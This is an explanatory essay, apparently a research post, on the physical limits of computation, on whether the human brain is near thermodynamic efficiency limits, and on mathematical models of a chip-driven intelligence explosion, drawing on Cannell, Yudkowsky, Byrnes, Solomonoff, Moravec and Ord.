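According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Michael Frank took up reversible computing in the 1990s, when he realised how much energy AI would use. He argues that any technology that erases information can beat the best possible CMOS only by a modest factor, and that reversible computing is therefore the only way to keep improving general-purpose computers indefinitely. He knows of no valid argument from fundamental physics that sets a limit on reversible computing.

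Frank's strongest evidence is a set of superconducting circuits that lost less energy per device than Landauer's limit allows for erasing a bit. He also cites a design by Ralph Merkle and colleagues for logic gates made of tiny diamond-like rods and rotating joints. They calculated that each gate would lose 3.9 × 10⁻²⁶ joules, about 1/74,000 of the Landauer limit, while working at around a gigahertz. Nobody can build it, because it requires placing individual atoms precisely. Markov is more sceptical about the superconducting circuits because, he says, they apparently fail to scale to large sizes.

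Frank's argument that irreversible machines have an efficiency ceiling is sound. His argument about reversible machines shows only that nobody has found a limit on their efficiency, which is weak evidence that engineers can build a useful one. Frank wrote in 2018 that adiabatic CMOS was arguably too slow to be worthwhile in the near term, and that reversible computing in general would need better oscillators, new design tools and probably billions of dollars. He has since joined Vaire, a London company trying to sell reversible chips.

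In May 2025 Vaire claimed that tests of its components showed it could halve the electricity that many computations use, but nobody had independently verified this when Kahn (2025) reported it for Fortune. In August the company tested a complete chip called Ice River, which combines reversible logic and an oscillating power supply on one piece of silicon. It used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If these factors are the energy used without recovery divided by the energy used with it, the adder saved 29 percent, which agrees with the Science News figure.

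A factor of 1.41 equals about 14 months of ordinary progress in AI hardware. But Vaire meant the chip to prove that energy recovery works, and its engineers put most of their effort into the power supply. Hannah Earley, a co-founder, told eeNews Europe that the logic was deliberately simple and unoptimised, and that a second chip would focus on the logic. None of the articles Vaire listed on its website up to September 2026 announced a result from the second chip.

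The other results of 2026 come from simulations. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) found that adiabatic gates could use as little as about a fifth of the energy of ordinary CMOS, but only at reduced clock speeds. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) modelled a very cold circuit that recycled 29/30 of its energy from each clock cycle to the next. A working version would save less than this, because the refrigerator needed to cool it would use many times the energy that the circuit still loses.

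### Ultimate bounds and black holes

In the 1960s Hans Bremermann estimated the maximum rate at which any piece of matter could compute. He combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum mechanics, which requires more energy for faster changes, and got a limit of mc²/h bits per second for a mass m, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram.

Seth Lloyd's calculation of 2000 starts from a theorem about how fast a quantum system can move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. A system with energy E can do this at most 4E/h times a second. One kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so

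4 × 9 × 10¹⁶ / (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

The B200 performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The operations in Lloyd's bound are simpler than a FLOP, but even if one FLOP took 1,000 of them, the B200 would be more than 31 orders of magnitude below the bound. To reach it, a computer would have to turn all of its mass into energy and use all of that energy for computing. A kilogram of matter holds as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb, and nobody knows how to control it.

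Markov reports that Moore's law could continue for another 150 years under Lloyd's bound and 600 under a similar one by Kraus, while the industry's own roadmap at the time projected 10 to 20. He considers such bounds too loose to constrain practical computers. They are also little help in forecasting, because they depend only on a machine's mass and energy, not on how quickly chips improve. Estimating when computers will reach a bound requires a rate of progress, which depends on materials, factories and money.

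A computer can only grow so large before it collapses into a black hole. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Roberts imagines an AI that keeps adding processors to itself. Its mass grows in proportion to the number of processors, but its radius grows only with the cube root of that number, so it eventually collapses under its own gravity. Roberts puts the threshold at roughly 10³⁷ processors. A server with eight H100s weighs 130 kilograms and takes up 0.15 cubic metres. At that density, the computer would collapse at about 3 × 10³⁸ kilograms, or 150 million times the mass of the Sun. Turning the whole Earth into such servers would produce about 4 × 10²³ processors, more than 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

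Roberts uses the calculation to argue that unlimited computation is impossible, so any cycle of AI improving AI must eventually stop. He accepts that the limit probably doesn't matter to people who think of AI as a technology, even an extremely powerful one, and he expects money to run out much sooner. He estimates that if each new generation of AI supercomputer costs ten times as much as the last, about five more generations would use up the world's entire economic output.

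## Is the human brain already near the physical limits?

The brain is far from the physical limits on any possible computer, but it may be within a few orders of magnitude of the best a conventional machine could do at the same work. The distance matters for forecasts of a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the brain uses a million times more energy than it has to, engineers who match its efficiency could still improve on it a millionfold. If it is close to the limit, hardware will have little room left to improve by the time they match it.

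Even a millionfold improvement in efficiency would take 20 years if efficiency doubled every year, and 47 years if it grew 1.34 times a year, the recent rate for AI supercomputers. A sudden takeoff based on hardware therefore needs both room to improve and an AI that speeds up the improvement.

### Cannell's estimate

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2022 that the brain is efficient. He assumes it uses 10 watts, rather than the usual estimate of about 20. He estimated the least power a conventional machine would need to do the brain's work, starting with the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another.

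The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and each passes on a signal about once every two seconds. Cannell counts each signal as one multiplication and addition, or a handful of such pairs, because a synapse weakens or strengthens the signal and the receiving neuron adds up the results. That gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

These operations are analogue, so the size of a flow of charged particles carries the value. A flow of N particles varies by chance by about √N, and a synapse can therefore distinguish only about √N levels. To match the 256 levels of an 8-bit number, it needs about 256², or 65,000, particles. If each one dissipates 0.1 electronvolts, an operation takes

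65,000 × 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ J ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ J

and all the synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt.

For the wiring, Cannell divided every nerve fibre into segments a nanometre long and assumed that sending a bit through each segment takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The brain has about a million kilometres of fibre, or 10¹⁸ segments, and each carries perhaps 10 bits per second. This adds another watt. The total is one to two watts, so on these assumptions the brain's 10 watts are within a factor of ten of the minimum.

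Cannell also argued that a much smaller brain would overheat, and that running slowly is a sensible use of the brain's limited power. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while a chip's clock ticks a billion times or more. Running the same circuit a million times faster would take 10 megawatts instead of 10 watts.

He expected conventional chips to be near their limits too, becoming at most three times as energy-efficient as the graphics processors of 2021. NVIDIA's B200 is already 2.9 times as efficient as the A100 of 2020 at equal precision. Part of that gain came from better chip design, which an estimate based on transistor limits leaves out.

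Cannell (2023) concluded in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that if the brain is efficient in both hardware and software, there is "little to no room for recursive self improvement". Physics supports at most the claim that the brain's hardware is efficient. To support the claim about software, Cannell relied on how closely successful AI systems resemble the brain and on his own record of predictions.

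### Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude

Cannell was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who expects a sudden and catastrophic takeoff. According to Cannell, Yudkowsky claimed in late 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limits.

Yudkowsky defended his view in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 post that offered money for a serious check of the argument. He pointed out that a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to transmit one signal, and the cell then has to pump them back. Thousands of ions also flow in through the cell membrane, and the cell has to pump them out. He did not see how a process with so many irreversible steps could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit.

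Cannell replied that a precise analogue operation needs that many particles. The disagreement therefore depends on how much precision a synapse needs. Each extra bit quadruples the number of particles, so a 4-bit operation needs only 256 particles and about 1/256 of the energy of an 8-bit one. Cannell cited measurements that put the average precision of some synapses at about 5 bits, but he argued that learning needs around 8 and that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy. AI chips now do much of their work with 4-bit numbers. If 4 bits were also enough for a synapse, the minimum power for all the brain's synapses would drop to a few thousandths of a watt at most, and the brain would be anywhere near the limit only because of its wires.

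*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply posted under the name DaemonicSigil, objects that physics does not require the operation to be analogue. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could dissipate as little as 0.32 electronvolts, the Landauer limit for erasing its 16 input bits. Reliable switches need not add much to this, because a machine can in principle recover most of their energy.

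The table compares four possible minimums with the brain's energy use, which is 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ joules per operation if the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second on 10 watts. The middle rows use the 320-gate multiplier and the reliable switch from the earlier estimate for chips. All four minimums exclude the energy used by the wires.

| Minimum for one 8-bit operation | Energy (joules) | How many times more the brain uses |
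|---|---|---|
| Erase only the 16 input bits, at the Landauer limit | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 200,000 to 2 million |
| Erase the output of all 320 gates, at the Landauer limit | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 11,000 to 110,000 |
| The same 320 gates with reliable switches that lose their energy | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 130 to 1,300 |
| Cannell's noisy analogue operation | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 to 100 |

Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude fit the first row, which only a reversible computer could approach. Cannell replied to DaemonicSigil that he had meant conventional, irreversible machines, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He also said that almost nobody works on reversible computing. That is still close to true in 2026, and the best test chip saves about 30 percent. But arguing that reversible computers are hard to engineer is weaker than arguing that physics forbids them, especially if the engineers may be AI systems more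 capable than people.

### Are wires near a floor?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, disputed Cannell's figure for wires. He argued that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, and that all the digital information on Earth travels around the Sun every year using almost none. A chip wire uses as much energy as it does because it charges up to the supply voltage, but it could in principle carry a bit at a far lower voltage.

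In a millimetre of chip wire, with its capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads, heat makes the voltage fluctuate by

√(k_BT/C) = √(4.1 × 10⁻²¹ / 2 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 0.14 millivolts

Suppose the wire signals with 0 and 10 millivolts. A receiver that divides them at 5 millivolts has a margin of 35 times the noise, so heat would practically never cause an error. For a stream of random bits, the average energy is

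¼CV² = ¼ × 2 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.01² = 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ J

per bit. Cannell's rule gives 10⁻¹³ joules for the same millimetre, 20,000 times as much. His figure is therefore not a thermodynamic floor. Ordinary wires at 0.7 volts already use only a quarter of it.

Cannell thought his rule had to reflect something real because it implies almost exactly the capacitance of actual wires, but it does this only near one volt. He took the segment length from the electron's wavelength, which grows as the voltage falls. At 10 millivolts, the same reasoning implies ten times the capacitance, while a real wire's capacitance stays the same.

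Low-voltage wires are hard to use because of the transistors at their ends. Ten millivolts on a gate changes the current by less than a factor of 1.5, far too little to switch the transistor off. Byrnes estimated that an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts and a wire less than one, so chips use several hundred thousand times more energy on their wires than they need to overcome noise. Engineers could avoid this extra energy use with a tiny voltage converter in front of each gate, or with a different kind of switch. For example, the force on a tiny mechanical arm holding a charge of 1,000 electrons would be 1,000 times the force on a single electron at the same voltage. Byrnes considered several such devices physically sound but did not expect factories to produce them soon.

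Cannell later said he regretted calling his wire figure fundamental. He had meant a trade-off between size and energy for devices that pack single electrons as tightly as possible. By his own numbers, nerve fibres with an insulating sheath use about a twentieth of the energy they would under his rule.

The cooling argument does not set a limit either. Cannell calculated that a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it could lose heat only by radiation. But blood cools brains and heatsinks cool chips by direct contact, which removes heat much faster. Cannell noted that graphics processors give off nearly a million watts per square metre, about 1,000 times his figure for the brain. He also assumed that the smaller brain would use the same amount of power, although by his own reasoning it would use less because its wires would be shorter.

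Cannell's more modest claim about conventional chips holds up better. Wires dominate their energy use, and nobody has a practical way to run them at a few millivolts. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated separately that such chips can improve by only two or three orders of magnitude.

### A data centre can use more than 20 watts

Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, a far less efficient machine could compete with it. Evolution had to build a brain that a person could carry and feed, but an AI company can buy more power. In the discussion of the prize, Byrnes pointed out that a server with a person's abilities that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its 20 kilowatts would cost $2 an hour.

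Energy would still limit how many such machines could run. Cannell calculated that running 250 million of them at 20 kilowatts each would take 5 terawatts, which he thought was more than the world produced. But he said that chips would run out long before electricity did.

Cannell did not expect AI to stay weak. He thought that if researchers understood the rest of how the brain works, about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized model at human speed, using a kilowatt or less per copy. The processors would have to run many copies at once because a chip, unlike a synapse, stores its numbers away from the circuits that use them. By his estimate, moving 10¹⁵ bits three centimetres takes 3,000 joules, so doing this 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. Sharing each transfer among 1,000 copies reduces this to 300 watts per copy.

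### A pessimistic forecast from 2023

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for a contest on AI forecasts, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the brain's efficiency to argue that cheap human-level AI is far off. Sanders was then working at OpenAI and had studied alternatives to the silicon transistor for his doctorate. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They multiplied their estimated probabilities for ten necessary steps and got 0.4 percent. They gave one of those steps, bringing the cost of running such an AI below $25 an hour, a 16 percent chance.

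One estimate of the brain's computing power starts from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. This is multiplied by 1,000 because researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one real neuron, and by 100 because a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire, which gives 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. At the upper end, an AI that needed as much computation as a brain would need a million H100s, and the electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour.

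Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then looked for five orders of magnitude of savings in energy cost:

- They gave cheaper electricity less than a 1 percent chance. A hundred million AIs at a gigawatt each would use about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.
- They also gave more efficient transistors less than 1 percent, because of the limit of 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current.
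- Better circuit design might yield a factor of seven in 15 years.
- An AI might need far less computation than a brain. They called this an open question and gave about a 30 percent chance that a thousandth or less would do.

They therefore judged it nearly impossible for transistors or power plants to produce the savings. They were almost certain that if cheap human-level AI arrived by 2043, it would be because the AI needed much less computation than the brain.

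Three years later, their view of transistor energy looks sound. The B200 is about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits, and about six times as efficient if it switches to 4-bit numbers. If efficiency improved by 34 percent a year, it would rise about 350-fold between 2023 and 2043. They may have been too cautious about price. They extrapolated growth of 27 percent a year in performance per dollar, but in Epoch AI's data it has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023.

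Their figure for the brain is much harder to defend. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. If the brain performed 10²¹ operations per second, it could erase fewer than seven bits in each, and at 10²⁰ at most 67. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier erases up to 320 bits per operation. The brain therefore can't be doing that many operations in the way a chip does them. The figure may still describe how much computation a chip would need to imitate neurons in detail.

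| Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) | FLOP/J at 20 watts | Compared with a B200 at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁴ (Cannell, low) | 10¹³ | About equal |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ (Cannell, high) | 10¹⁴ | 11 times as efficient |
| 10²⁰ (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low) | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 600,000 times |
| 10²¹ (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high) | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 6 million times |

The first two rows count each of Cannell's operations as a multiplication plus an addition. They also favor the chip by using its top speed, which it reaches only when it doesn't have to wait for data.

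The AI of 2026 is also evidence that useful mental work needs much less computation than this. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. On Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, it could imitate between one and 15 brains at a time. Yet such data centres serve many users at once with models that write software and solve research-level problems in mathematics. This favours the route that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought most likely to succeed, though it doesn't refute the forecast, which runs to 2043 and includes physical work that needs robots.

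### How many operations does intelligence need?

Energy per operation doesn't indicate how many operations a task takes. Estimates of the brain's computing power usually count the operations a computer would need to model it. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* makes this point about Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation would be enough to replicate the brain's performance by modelling its mechanisms. A participant in the prize discussion compared this to simulating a gas, which might take 10¹⁵ operations a second even though the gas itself performs none.

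Arithmetic is an extreme example of the brain's inefficiency. At 20 watts, the brain uses 1,600 joules in the 80 seconds that Nordhaus allows for multiplying two five-digit numbers on paper. A circuit at the 45 nm node multiplied two 32-bit numbers using 3.7 picojoules, about 400 trillion times less. Cannell accepted that the brain is inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and limited his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision.

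Nobody knows how much of reasoning, planning or scientific work resembles vision in this respect and how much resembles multiplication. People recognise an object in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps from one group of neurons to the next. Byrnes argued that neurons are too slow for evolution to have found a method that needs far fewer operations but has to perform 1,000 of them in sequence. A chip is fast enough to use such a method.

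An AI can also leave out what a job doesn't require. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the example of a call-centre worker, whose brain keeps running its visual system, sense of smell and athletic reflexes during a call, though an AI doing the same job would need none of them. But they warned that the first human-level AI might need more computation than a brain, since early designs are rarely efficient. By their reading, Carlsmith's estimates for the brain alone run from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. That range of six orders of magnitude is larger than the improvement in energy efficiency that conventional chips probably have left.

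## How do models get from faster chips to an intelligence explosion?

Models of an explosion driven by faster chips assume that AI systems running on the chips do the research that improves them. Each improvement then speeds up the AI researchers, so the next one arrives sooner. In the simplest model, the waiting times shrink so quickly that computing speed passes every finite level within four years. If each improvement must take some minimum time, this no longer happens, although progress could still be much faster than Moore's law.

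### Good's argument

I. J. Good's original argument is about designing machines in general and does not depend on chips. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good considered a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

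I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on transistors shrinking. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast network of artificial neurons, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would use.

The argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last, or how long each takes to build. Suppose the first redesign brings a gain of 10 percent, the next 5 percent, and each later one half as much as the one before. The machines then keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 percent better than the original. And if each machine takes ten years to build, even large gains add up slowly. A forecast therefore needs a model that puts numbers on both the gains and the build times.

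### Solomonoff's shrinking intervals

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) estimated that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, thanks to the work of a community of computer scientists. He reasoned that if AI systems doubled the size of that community, the cost should halve in two years instead.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gives a simpler version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over all the research behind it. After two years their chips are twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of research in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total is a geometric series:

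2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

Each doubling takes half the time left before the end of year 4, so infinitely many doublings fit before then. Mathematicians call this unlimited growth by a fixed date a finite-time singularity. Even before that date, the model predicts progress that no factory could deliver. After 20 doublings, computing is about a million times faster and the next doubling takes one minute.

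The series works only if the researchers think faster. Human engineers have long used computers to design computers, but a faster computer does not speed up its user's brain. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines Intel's engineers having to go back to the computers of 1998. He argues that progress would not drop to its 1998 rate, because the engineers would still have everything they had learned since then and would think as fast as before.

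Solomonoff's own model includes human researchers and a budget. Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. If R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, then

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c, where A = (ln 2)/4

In these equations, money adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper, and computing gets cheaper faster as the research community grows. With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and the research community becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Even a very small budget only delays the outcome, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

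Solomonoff forecast a research community at least 100 times larger within those 11 years, but he did not expect infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper.

Solomonoff's hardware forecast has held up fairly well. He put the cost of a machine with the brain's computing power at $10 million in 1985, which at his rate of progress would fall to about $10,000 by 2025. NVIDIA's H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2023, performs about as many operations per second as Cannell attributes to the brain. The 11 years in Solomonoff's model begin when the world has 10,000 such machines doing research, and the largest AI data centre now has more than a hundred times that capacity. Yet the price of computing is falling no faster than it did before 2006,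 so hardware alone has not set off the loop. Solomonoff treated machines with a scientist's problem-solving ability as a separate milestone, and thought the general theory of problem solving they needed could take one to 50 years to develop.

### When each doubling is harder than the last

Improvements may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A simple model, meant as an illustration and not as a forecast, shows how much this matters. Suppose each doubling of speed takes g times as much research effort as the one before (g is not a growth rate here). After n doublings, the next one takes gⁿ times the original effort, but the researchers work 2ⁿ times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes

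2 × (g/2)ⁿ years

If g is less than 2, the researchers speed up by more than the work gets harder, and the intervals between doublings add up to 4/(2 − g) years. If g is exactly 2, the two effects cancel and speed keeps doubling every two years. If g is more than 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

| g | First four intervals (years) | Time to become about 1,000 times faster | Date of the singularity |
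|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 years | Year 4 |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | Year 8 |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 16 years | Year 40 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | None |
| 2.2 | 2, 2.2, 2.4, 2.7 | 32 years | None |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 227 years | None |

When g is close to 2, early data are a poor guide to long-run growth. The first five doublings take 9 years if g is 1.9 and 10 years if g is 2, but growth reaches a singularity if g is 1.9 and stays exponential if g is 2. Ord makes the same point about models of this kind in general, since their behaviour near the boundary depends on small differences and measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy.

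Ord describes two kinds of diminishing returns, which he takes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. In the "fishing-out" effect, researchers find the best ideas first, and later ones take more work. In the "stepping-on-toes" effect, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The series above avoids much of the second effect, since its researchers become faster rather than more numerous. Solomonoff even thought that a machine n times the size would produce much more than n times as much science, because the parts of one machine can share their ideas completely, while two scientists have to talk.

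### How weak a speed-up is enough?

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest assumptions that still produce a singularity. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and first assumed that each unit of knowledge added multiplies speed by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed, V becomes infinite at a finite date, whether or not people add knowledge too.

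Moravec thought V = e^W, in which computing speed grows exponentially with knowledge, was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He also tried weaker relationships between speed and knowledge. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. The singularity returns if speed grows with the square of knowledge, as it would if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge.

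In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he worked with a single equation:

dV/dt = V^r

With r = 1, growth is exponential. With any r above 1, even slightly, V becomes infinite at a finite date. (In the illustration with g, the corresponding exponent is 2 − log₂ g, which is above 1 whenever g is below 2.)

The singularity can be very far away, however. If speed starts out growing at a rate of one doubling every two years, the singularity comes after 2.9 years with an exponent of 2, 29 years with an exponent of 1.1, and 289 years with an exponent of 1.01. With an exponent of 1.01, computers would be about 1,300 times faster after 20 years, compared with 1,024 times under ordinary doubling. Whether an equation has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to what happens over the next few decades.

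Moravec also found that the machines don't have to double in speed with each generation. Suppose every generation takes the same amount of research and the first one takes two years. If the researchers in generation n work n times as fast as the first, the total time is

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …) years

This sum has no limit, although a million generations would take only about 29 years. If the researchers in generation n work n² times as fast, the total is

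2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 3.3 years

The tenth generation is then 100 times as fast as the first, while repeated doubling would have made it 512 times as fast. The model still has a singularity because the intervals shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum.

There is a narrow band of growth rates between the exponential and the singular. Kurzweil favoured one of them,

dA/dt = k × A × log A

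where A measures capability. The growth rate is k log A, so it rises as A rises, but only slowly. The solution is a double exponential, which outruns every ordinary exponential and is still finite at every date. Going from a million to a trillion takes as long as going from a thousand to a million, and so does going from a trillion to a trillion trillion.

According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this equation because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. He justified its form by supposing that each of A researchers becomes more productive in proportion to log A by learning from the others, which gives a total of A log A. Kurzweil believed that the historical data already showed such growth, but Nordhaus's figures do not support this. Moravec found, however, that merely squaring the logarithm in the equation brings the singularity back.

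### Ord's generation time

In Moravec's and Kurzweil's equations, feedback is continuous, as if every researcher sped up the moment anyone thought of a slightly better chip. In reality, a new chip doesn't help researchers until somebody has made it. Because of this delay, the series of doublings ends after 4 years, while the continuous equation with an exponent of 2 and the same starting pace ends after 2.9 years.

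Ord compares the feedback loop in AI research to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before the system can amplify it again, so at a distance of 30 metres the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. A continuous model is good enough for such short steps, but one turn of the loop in AI research can take months or years.

He calls the length of one turn the generation time. If it never changes, no singularity is possible, because only a finite number of turns fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, an AI that squared its capability once a year, starting from 2, would reach 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first four years. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the AI's capability would still be finite in every later year.

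Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Let Tₙ be the length of turn n and Aₙ the capability after it. Capability becomes infinite by a fixed date if and only if

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level as n increases.

Ord calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. Both conditions are necessary for capability to become infinite in a finite time. If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, and if capability has an upper limit, even infinitely many turns cannot make it infinite. Together the conditions are sufficient, because all the turns then finish by a fixed date and capability has passed every level by that date.

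Doing better on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, generation times fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each turn multiplies A by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite, because the times have no finite sum. In another, turn n takes 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n, yet capability does become infinite.

Generation time differs from doubling time, though the two are easy to confuse. In the yearly squaring example, the doubling time shrinks towards zero because each year contains more doublings than the last, but the generation time stays at one year. Ord therefore argues that growth faster than exponential but without a singularity is the normal result of a strong feedback loop, rather than a rare intermediate case. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would not be evidence that a singularity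 is coming.

The theorem holds mathematically for any loop of this kind, but whether generation times in AI can shrink towards zero is an empirical question, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely. In his examples, a loop that improves the software around a model takes seconds, one that improves how developers train models takes months, and one that replaces EUV lithography takes decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains unless the slow ones advance too. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

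### A floor of six months

Suppose a new generation of chips always takes at least six months, however quickly its designers think. (Real chip factories take longer, but a short floor makes the effect clear.) The intervals become

2 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + … years

and the sum is infinite. The first three doublings arrive on schedule, after three and a half years. From then on, speed doubles every six months, or grows fourfold each year, and the singularity is gone.

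| Improvement in speed | Doubling every two years | Halving intervals, no floor | Halving intervals, six-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 6 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 512 times | 18 years | 4.0 years | 6.5 years |
| About a million times | 40 years | 4.0 years | 12 years |

The result is ordinary exponential growth, but fast enough to produce a millionfold improvement in 12 years, which would take 40 years under Moore's law. A slower loop, with a floor of one year, would have a smaller effect. Speed would double every year after the first two, much as performance per dollar did between 1985 and 2006.

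This assumes that each generation is only twice as fast as the last. Researchers who can think much faster than factories can build might use the waiting time to design a bigger step. If each generation after the third squared the speed, the speed would go from 8 to 64, then 4,096, then about 17 million, all within 18 months. So a minimum generation time prevents speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it doesn't limit the size of each step. For chips, that limit has to come from how much one redesign can improve a transistor, a wire or a circuit. Ord considers a constant proportional gain per generation quite plausible, which would give ordinary exponential growth.

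He also warns against feeling reassured if there is no singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### A ceiling as well as a floor

Physics limits how far conventional chips can improve, so their speed cannot keep doubling forever. On Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate, the limit for 4-bit arithmetic is about 520 times the energy efficiency of NVIDIA's B200. For a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity, that allows about nine doublings of speed. With no floor on the doubling time, the series reaches the ninth doubling just before the end of year 4. With the six-month floor it takes about six and a half years, and at one doubling every two years it takes 18.

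Because the limit is so low, it makes little difference whether the equations contain a singularity. Without the floor, the series reaches the limit only two and a half years sooner, and the final speed is the same. The more cautious assumptions about wires and voltages leave room for about a 40-fold improvement, and the series with a floor would then reach the limit in under five years.

At its recent pace, the training compute of the most advanced language models grows by a factor of 500 in a little under four years, and most of that growth doesn't come from better chips. An explosion confined to conventional chips would add a one-time gain of similar size. A much larger hardware explosion would need reversible computing or some other new technology, which designers would have to get working before conventional chips reached their limits.

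Progress would probably slow down gradually as it approached the ceiling. Ord describes the whole path in four phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. AI then shortens the generation time, and the growth rate rises. When the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally it bends towards a plateau. The standard equation for such a plateau is

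dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90 percent of its full value, and at half the ceiling it has dropped by half. Researchers who looked only at the trend would therefore see little sign of the limit until the last three or four doublings.

The ceiling in this calculation applies to the speed of chips, so an AI could keep improving after its chips had stopped if its developers found better algorithms. An AI could also reach the end of the series of doublings without becoming the machine that Good described. Ord points out that most recent models of AI improving AI track the efficiency of computing, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence itself. A million copies of a researcher, or one copy running a million times faster, may still fail at a problem if the researcher can't recognise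 a good answer. He thinks that even with unlimited computing, current methods might do badly at tasks where no program can check the answers.

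## Could AI speed up the development of chips enough?

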